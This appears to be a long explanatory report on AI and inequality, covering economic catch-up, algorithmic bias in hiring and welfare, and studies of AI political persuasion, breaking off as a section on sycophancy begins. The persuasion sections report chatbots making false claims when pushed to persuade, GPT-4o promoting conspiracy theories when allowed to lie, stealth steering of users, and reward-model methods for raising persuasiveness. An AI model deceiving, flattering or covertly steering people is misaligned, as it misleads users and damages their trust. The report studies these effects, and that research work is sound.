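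Falling AI prices help less with bargaining than with tutoring. A student with a good free tutor learns just as much when a richer student has a better one, but a buyer whose free agent is as good as last year's best may still get a worse deal from a seller with this year's best. This disadvantage shrinks only if extra capability eventually stops improving the deals that agents make. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic agent service and to create credentials that let people restrict their agents to dealing with agents of similar ability. It also notes that agents could help users counter the great power that online platforms already have over them.

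### Cheap labour and catch-up growth

Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that this is because poor countries have many workers who could produce much more with better equipment, and because importing equipment and techniques is easier than inventing them. They credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that this advantage disappears when machines can replace workers.

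Suppose a rich country has ten times as much capital per person as a poor one, and both use the same technology. If capital and labour share income in the usual way, with a third going to capital and an elasticity of substitution of 1, then:

income per person ∝ k^(1/3)

return on capital ∝ k^(−2/3)

Suppose a rich country has ten times as much capital per person as a poor one. While production still needs workers, the rich country's income per person is only 2.2 times the poor country's, and a new machine earns 4.6 times as much in the poor country, so investors have a strong reason to build there. If machines can do all the work, income per person is proportional to capital per person. The income gap then rises to ten times, because the poor country's workers no longer make up for its lack of machines. A new machine earns the same in both countries, so investors have no special reason to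 choose the poor one. If both countries save the same share of their income, neither gains on the other.

Some poor countries have oil or minerals that an automated economy would need. But natural resources account for only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. This is weak evidence against Korinek and Stiglitz, because their argument concerns machines that can also sew shirts and harvest crops. Countries where AI can do little of the work may also have less to gain from it. Slow growth in poorer countries today doesn't show that the argument is coming true, either.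 The World Bank has called the 2020s a "lost decade" for them, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* attributes this to a series of shocks, including the economic effects of the Iran war.

### Free models and scarce chips

Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, are a good reason to expect poorer countries to keep up for now. A clinic that can't hire a specialist could use an open model to interpret a scan, and a local company could adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. As long as production needs workers, AI makes catching up easier by supplying some of the expertise that poor countries previously had to import or spend decades teaching.

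Free models no longer help in the same way under full automation. If every country has the same software, income depends on who owns the chips, robots and power stations, which, unlike the models, are not free. The poor country in the example would still have a tenth of the machines.

Ownership of AI chips is already very uneven between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. Everyone else, including smaller American companies, owned less than a quarter. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap.

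A country can use AI without owning chips. A hospital in Nairobi with enough money and a reliable connection can rent time on an American company's chips as easily as a hospital in Ohio can. But the rent goes abroad, and the company or the US government can cut off access.

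## Do automated decisions repeat existing disadvantages?

AI can disadvantage people who never use it. Employers use software to screen job applications, hospitals use it to choose patients for extra care, and governments use it to look for benefit fraud. In several well-documented cases, such software has repeated existing disadvantages. But human decisions are biased too, and an algorithm's bias can be easier to find and correct.

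### Predicting the wrong thing

Developers often can't measure what they care about, such as how ill a patient is, so they train a model to predict something easier to measure, such as how much the patient's care will cost. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and has care that costs $8,000 a year, while the other lives far from a clinic and has care that costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier.

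*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that a commercial algorithm repeated an existing disadvantage when US health systems used it to pick patients for extra help. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted healthcare costs, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

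These figures cover one product and patients enrolled at a single hospital system between 2013 and 2015. A more powerful model would not have solved the problem by itself, because it would only have predicted costs more accurately. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule against discrimination through software that supports decisions about patients.

Hiring software can have the same flaw. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model therefore measured how similarly an applicant played to existing staff. If the client had hired those employees through a biased process,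 that similarity could be a poor measure of ability to do the job.

### Decisions that produce the next data

A model's decisions can also distort the data that developers use to train its successor. Suppose two groups of benefit claimants are the same size, and 5% of the claims in each group contain errors. Officials suspect the first group more, so they check 400 of its claims and 100 of the second group's. They find 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. A model that learns only from this list of errors will send 80% of next year's checks to the first group, and 80% of the errors officials find will again come from that group. The first group will keep getting most of the checks because officials initially suspected it more, even though both groups have the same error rate.

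A careful developer can fix the problem in this example by dividing the number of errors by the number of checks, which gives 5% for both groups. Hiring and lending are harder, because an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a bank never finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. They can learn this only by accepting some people the model would reject, or by finding another decision-maker who accepted such people.

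### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit in 2005, and its tax authorities enforced it with harsh anti-fraud rules. In 2013 they added a model that scored applications for the risk of errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model used Dutch citizenship as one input and gave non-citizens higher risk scores. Part of the model learned from experience without new instructions from programmers, so a loop like the one above was possible. Officials could not see details of the information behind a score.

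When the model selected a family, officials suspended the benefit and opened an investigation. They asked the parents for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing or wrong. The fraud operation had to seize enough money to cover its own costs, which gave officials a reason to demand repayment whether or not an accusation was correct. Parents who had forgotten a signature, or had paid their own contribution late, had to return large sums all at once. Some went into debt or lost their jobs or homes. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

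Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Officials used it to help choose which families to check, and the rules determined what happened to those families. If officials had chosen families at random and applied the same rules, they would probably have ruined about as many people, but fewer of them would have been foreign citizens. Few families would have lost their homes over a small mistake if parents had been allowed to correct a missing signature, though foreign citizens would still have faced unfair suspicion because of the model.

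Redress has taken years. Officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 compensation applications by the end of 2025, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Its upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), reports that recognised victims received an average of about €40,400 and that about 60% got the minimum of €30,000. Payments totalled more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 parents were paid. The state also cancelled public debts and paid off private arrears for nearly all affected parents with debts from that period, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site.

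By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had also claimed compensation for further damage. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), a junior finance minister, told parliament that the old procedure would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to handle these claims, and that the government aims to finish paying by the end of 2027. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents received compensation wrongly. The minister rejects this because the records NRC used show only that officials sent letters, not how the parents responded. The minister also refuses to reopen the cases, so nobody will establish the exact number of victims.

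### Many employers, one screen

If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. If all ten use the same screening algorithm, the chance is one in two. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming term for planting a single crop.

Real employers are somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Its software advised against 42% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected those applicants without further review. Among people who applied for four jobs, the software advised against 10% every time. If each job had turned away 42% independently, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the software advised against 4% every time,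 compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. These comparisons are rough because some jobs rejected far more people than others, but a baseline using each job's own rejection rate also underestimated how many people were rejected every time.

Only 42 of pymetrics's 555 models screened applicants for more than one employer. However, the company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect almost a year of applications. Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people applying for a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every screen below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

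The study doesn't show how much of this pattern comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants are weaker than others, and ten independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections looked almost perfectly independent. But that experiment used invented applicants who were about equally appealing, so it couldn't show how often employers agree about real ones.

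Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger of employers sharing an algorithm. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms employers use. Once the top candidate has taken a job, the second choice at that firm can be the first choice at the next. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to detect, since there is only one ranking to check.

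This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it matters less to someone who is repeatedly among the ten left without jobs. If the 90 jobs last a year and everyone then applies again, a fixed ranking leaves one person in ten out of work for three years running, compared with one in 1,000 under a new random ranking each year. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms often change their algorithms, which would move some people up, but a small update might leave the bottom of the list mostly unchanged.

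Employers can also be worse off when they share a hiring algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that this can lower the average quality of hiring even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. When firms all rely on the same ranking, they make the same mistakes, so no firm hires the good candidates the others missed.

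### Language models as recruiters

Researchers test hiring models by giving them pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of identity. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite such candidates to a phone interview, using about 24,000 pairs per model for race and 48,000 for gender. The table gives five of the results in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White or male candidates.

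| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The oldest model had nearly the same racial bias as human employers, who contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often in the experiment with 83,000 applications. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White candidates, and most favoured Black ones, by up to 3 percentage points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal. But they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't show that its bias was typical of that generation.

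Other audits have found different results, partly because they test different decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 candidates. All five gave the male version of the same candidate a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. But the two versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. An employer could therefore pass an audit of its interview invitations and still underpay women.

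Keita and colleagues also review two audits from 2025. In one, a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones across about 361,000 résumés. In the other, adding realistic details about the employer led models to favour Black and female candidates by up to 12 points, and simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models gave women lower scores when job adverts used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's identity, which many real applications lack.

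Together, these audits are good evidence that the direction of a language model's bias depends on the model, the task and the instructions, so an employer can't assume that a tool is fair because a related model passed someone else's test. The audits give little support to the claim that language models consistently disadvantage the groups that employers have disadvantaged in the past.

### When an algorithm can be fairer than people

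Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. A biased algorithm can still be an improvement if it replaces a more biased person.

The best-known evidence on this question concerns bail. US judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether they will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases to make the same prediction. In their simulations, following the algorithm could have jailed fewer people without increasing missed court dates or crime, while also reducing racial disparities among those jailed.

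Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, and the records show whether those people returned to court.

The bail result depends partly on what the algorithm predicted. A missed court date is close to what the judge is supposed to predict, whereas cost was a poor measure of illness. If the algorithm had predicted arrests instead, it would partly have predicted where police patrol. The study was also a simulation, and real judges can ignore a score or follow it only when it agrees with them. More accurate predictions can also widen disparities between racial groups, as machine learning did in research on US lending cited by Gao and colleagues.

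Algorithms are easier to test and correct than people. A researcher can change the name on an application, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A developer who finds that a model was trained to predict the wrong outcome can correct it for every future patient at once, which is much easier than retraining thousands of doctors. But somebody with access to the system has to look for the problem and want to fix it.

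### What discrimination law can detect

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking method that shuts out one group much more often without sufficient justification. Under a common rule of thumb, regulators look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

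The result depends on whether investigators pool all jobs or examine each one separately. Across all jobs, the pymetrics software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, about 11% of jobs failed the test for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Totals can hide this because jobs that favour one group offset jobs that favour another. The disparities appeared even though the games did not explicitly contain demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

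Investigators also need demographic data on applicants, but about 60% of the people in the pymetrics data hadn't given their race. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias, but Bommasani and colleagues report that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them. The European Union classes hiring systems as high-risk but has postponed the duties of their providers and users until December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

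Even perfect data on race would not have exposed the health algorithm's flaw without a separate measure of illness. If every employer rejects an applicant because of an unusual result in a game used in hiring, discrimination law offers little protection unless that result is connected to race, age, disability or another protected trait.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits can continue, and the most important is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, discriminated against them by race, age, disability and other traits. According to the law firm Akin, the court allowed the case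 to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent, because the customers had plausibly delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to Workday. Software companies could therefore be directly liable for discrimination.

In June 2026 the judge let most of the remaining claims go ahead but dismissed one about Asian American applicants, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In July the judge refused to allow Workday an early appeal of a ruling that job applicants can bring age-based disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated.

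In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday does not have to give the applicants its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protects it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company can therefore sometimes withhold the results of its own bias tests from the people suing it.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them, that employers make the decisions, and that the data it handed over contains no ages. It also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features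 as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence for Workday, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success at the same employers before and after those employers switched the features on. The judge will hear Workday's request on 9 March 2027.

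## How persuasive is AI, and what makes it so?

AI gives someone informational power only if it can change what other people believe, and controlled experiments clearly show that it can. In these experiments, talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes moves people's views on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. It is much less clear how many votes this could win, because the researchers paid people to have these conversations.

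### Measuring persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, collecting 76,977 responses from UK adults across three experiments. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to persuade them of one side. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

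Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with AI was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by about 9. Conversation may not always have this advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

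### Model size, post-training and personal data

AI's persuasiveness rises slowly with model size, so being able to train larger models gives the richest developers only a limited advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.6 points.

Post-training can matter more than model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

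The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model rated highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-weight models. The smaller of the two rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in all. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the reward model, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

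Training open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no measurable difference to how persuasive they were. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. They trained a small open-weight model on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments from which it learned to prefer the more persuasive one. The second stage increased the model's effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations, and the third by only 0.03.

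However, a model trained only on conspiracy websites is a low standard to beat. With 835 people in five groups, the study could also have missed a gain of 0.2 standard deviations from the third stage. Participants read texts instead of having conversations. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the 6-point effect of GPT-4o's messages. Together, the two studies suggest that extra training can make a small, cheap model more persuasive, but they don't show which method works best.

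Personal data added little to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and trained others with details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. A personal profile may add little because any chatbot can already respond to what a person has just said.

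A well-known 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Dalmiere and colleagues, seems to contradict this. GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

### The role of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points achieved by models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than those given this basic instruction.

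The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found the same pattern when comparing AI with people. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved participants' views on UK policies, relative to a neutral chat.

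| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI beat the debaters mainly by writing more in the same time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the length and speed of the replies changed too.

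### Conflicting evidence about facts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with campaign advertisements in two surveys of 19,145 people. A short video in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for a conversation with AI. An advertisement against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 5.9 points, a figure adapted from an earlier study, compared with 13.6 for AI. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least.

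These figures measure how many more people took the persuader's side, so they aren't comparable with points on a 100-point scale. The comparison with advertisements also favours AI because participants typically read over 600 words from the chatbot, which takes longer than watching a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

Chen and colleagues used the same instruction about facts and evidence as Hackenburg and colleagues, but it didn't make the models more persuasive overall. The table shows the results of their second survey in percentage points.

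| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error. But in the first survey, the instruction also reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Conversations with more sources, evidence and numbers changed people's minds no more than others did. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was associated with larger changes, and directly challenging the participant with smaller ones. These correlations may not be causal, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

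The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. A fact-checker could verify "Rents rose after the reform", but the claim has no number and cites no source, so it might count under one measure and not the other. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared averages for whole groups, while Chen and colleagues compared individual conversations. If sceptical people ask for more evidence, the conversations with the most evidence will include many people who are hard to persuade, which could hide any benefit of the evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instruction affects different models differently, and they tested newer models on only two issues.

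The later contest with debaters is evidence that claims still matter for newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, though 13 groups are few and they differed in other ways too. This supports the view that making many relevant claims helps AI to persuade, but not that adding statistics and citations, or telling any model to use facts, will reliably make it more persuasive.

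### The cost in accuracy

Models that make more claims tend to get a larger share of them wrong. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model also made open-weight models slightly less accurate.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and people who disagreed at first by 26.5 points. This version made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Someone who talked to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

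The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing others (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

People are poor at noticing these false claims. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Whether a persuasive AI's claims are true therefore depends mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

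### The same ability used for the truth

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model responded to the evidence each person gave, and participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, an effect that was still present two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

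AI can also promote conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it, with permission to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. People who heard the case for the theory also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger than the other group did.

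A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments removed most of the harmful effect. GPT-4o then raised belief in a conspiracy theory by only 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11.0. Even without this instruction, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start after a second conversation corrected the false claims. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. These safeguards work if the company or campaign running the model wants them, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

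The loss of accuracy also seems to come from asking a model to persuade, not from chatbots in general. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that, in a UK experiment, people who researched political topics with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who used a search engine.

### Candidates, ballot measures and petitions

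Voters often have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

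Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier US elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, reports an effect above 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Fewer voters had probably made up their minds about psychedelics than about Trump.

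The chatbots became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may simply make a model worse at conversation, so the result doesn't prove that facts made the chatbots persuasive. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to the facts.

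Much of the effect fades. After a month, about a third of it remained in the US experiment, and between 36% and 42% remained for GPT-4o in the UK. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that persuades someone in spring can therefore expect to lose most of the benefit by an autumn election.

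Elections also depend on what people do, and changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a neutral chat, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed the most opinions didn't collect the most signatures. Telling the chatbots to use facts was among the most effective instructions for changing opinions, but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign.

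The two effects also came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Campaigns might therefore gain more by using AI to get their own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents. However, signing an online petition takes much less effort than going to a polling station.

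### From conversations to votes

Suppose a campaign approaches a million people, 5% of them hold a conversation with its chatbot, and 2% of those change their vote:

votes changed = people approached × share who talk × share who change their vote

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1,000

If all 1,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 2,000 votes, which could decide a very close election. But an ordinary advertisement that reached the whole million and changed one vote in 500 would win twice as many votes as the chatbot.

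The 2% may be too low. Rand said about one in 25 participants in the US and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported a changed voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. At the US rate, the campaign would change 2,000 votes. If only a third of these changes lasted a month, about 670 would be left on election day.

The 5% is the more uncertain figure, because researchers pay people to talk to their chatbots, while campaigns mostly have to rely on people being interested. People seldom talk to chatbots about elections on their own initiative. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite data from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% were requests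 for advice on how to vote. The people who do raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. If only 0.5% of the million people talked to the campaign's chatbot, it would change 100 votes.

Opposing campaigns reduce the effect further. Most experiments present only one side, but a real voter may hear from both. Two campaigns that are equally persuasive and reach equally many people roughly cancel out. Opponents can also accuse the chatbot of political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that people find a chatbot less persuasive if they think it is biased.

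Repeated contact could make up for some of the fading. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 3 points, a third of the total effect survives each month, and the campaign talks to them every month. The effect just after each conversation then rises towards a limit:

3 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 4.5 points

So a year of monthly conversations leaves the person only 1.5 times as far from their original view as a single conversation just before the election would. Even this estimate assumes that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first and that the person is still replying.

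### Does cheap persuasion favour the rich?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe how persuasive AI could concentrate influence or spread it. Large companies, governments and well-funded campaigns could get the best systems first and use them much more widely. But small charities and local activists could also afford a persuader that outperforms professional canvassers.

The evidence on models mostly favours the second possibility. Persuasiveness rises slowly with model size, and a reward model brought a small open-weight model up to the level of a recent frontier model. A rich campaign may therefore gain little from buying a better model, but it could gain more from private post-training methods, which are harder for others to copy.

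The cost of reaching people is a larger obstacle for poor campaigns. Suppose approaching the million people in the example above costs $100,000. If AI holds the 50,000 conversations at 5 cents each, they add only $2,500, and each changed vote costs about $103. If human canvassers earn $20 an hour and each conversation takes 14 minutes, the conversations add about $233,000, and each changed vote costs about $333, assuming the canvassers are as persuasive as the AI. With AI, nearly all of the campaign's costs are for reaching people, so making AI cheaper would hardly help.

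At these prices, AI lets a campaign with $20,000 change about 195 votes instead of 60, and one with $2 million change about 19,500 instead of 6,000. The richer campaign still changes 100 times as many votes, and its lead in votes more than triples. Its advantage shrinks only when the richer campaign starts to run out of people to approach. AI can therefore help poor campaigns do things they couldn't afford before, yet still not help them catch up with rich ones.

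The companies that supply the models may gain more than either campaign. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could influence a contest even if both sides had equal access. Open-weight models limit this power, because a campaign can switch to one if a supplier refuses to help. But the owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience and doesn't have to pay to reach it, although users rarely bring up politics. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments about a basic income into ordinary conversations for eight weeks, they estimated that support shifted by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation.

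## Can AI products steer their users without the users noticing?

People can discount a chatbot's arguments when they know it is trying to persuade them. They have less reason to be on guard when it praises them, keeps a conversation going or finishes their sentences. In experiments, all three have influenced people, who often didn't notice or didn't mind. But most of these experiments measured the effects within minutes, so it is unclear how long they last.

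### How a model learns to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. A developer can cause it by accident. Post-training rewards answers that score highly, and the score usually combines several measures, such as accuracy and how much users like the answer.

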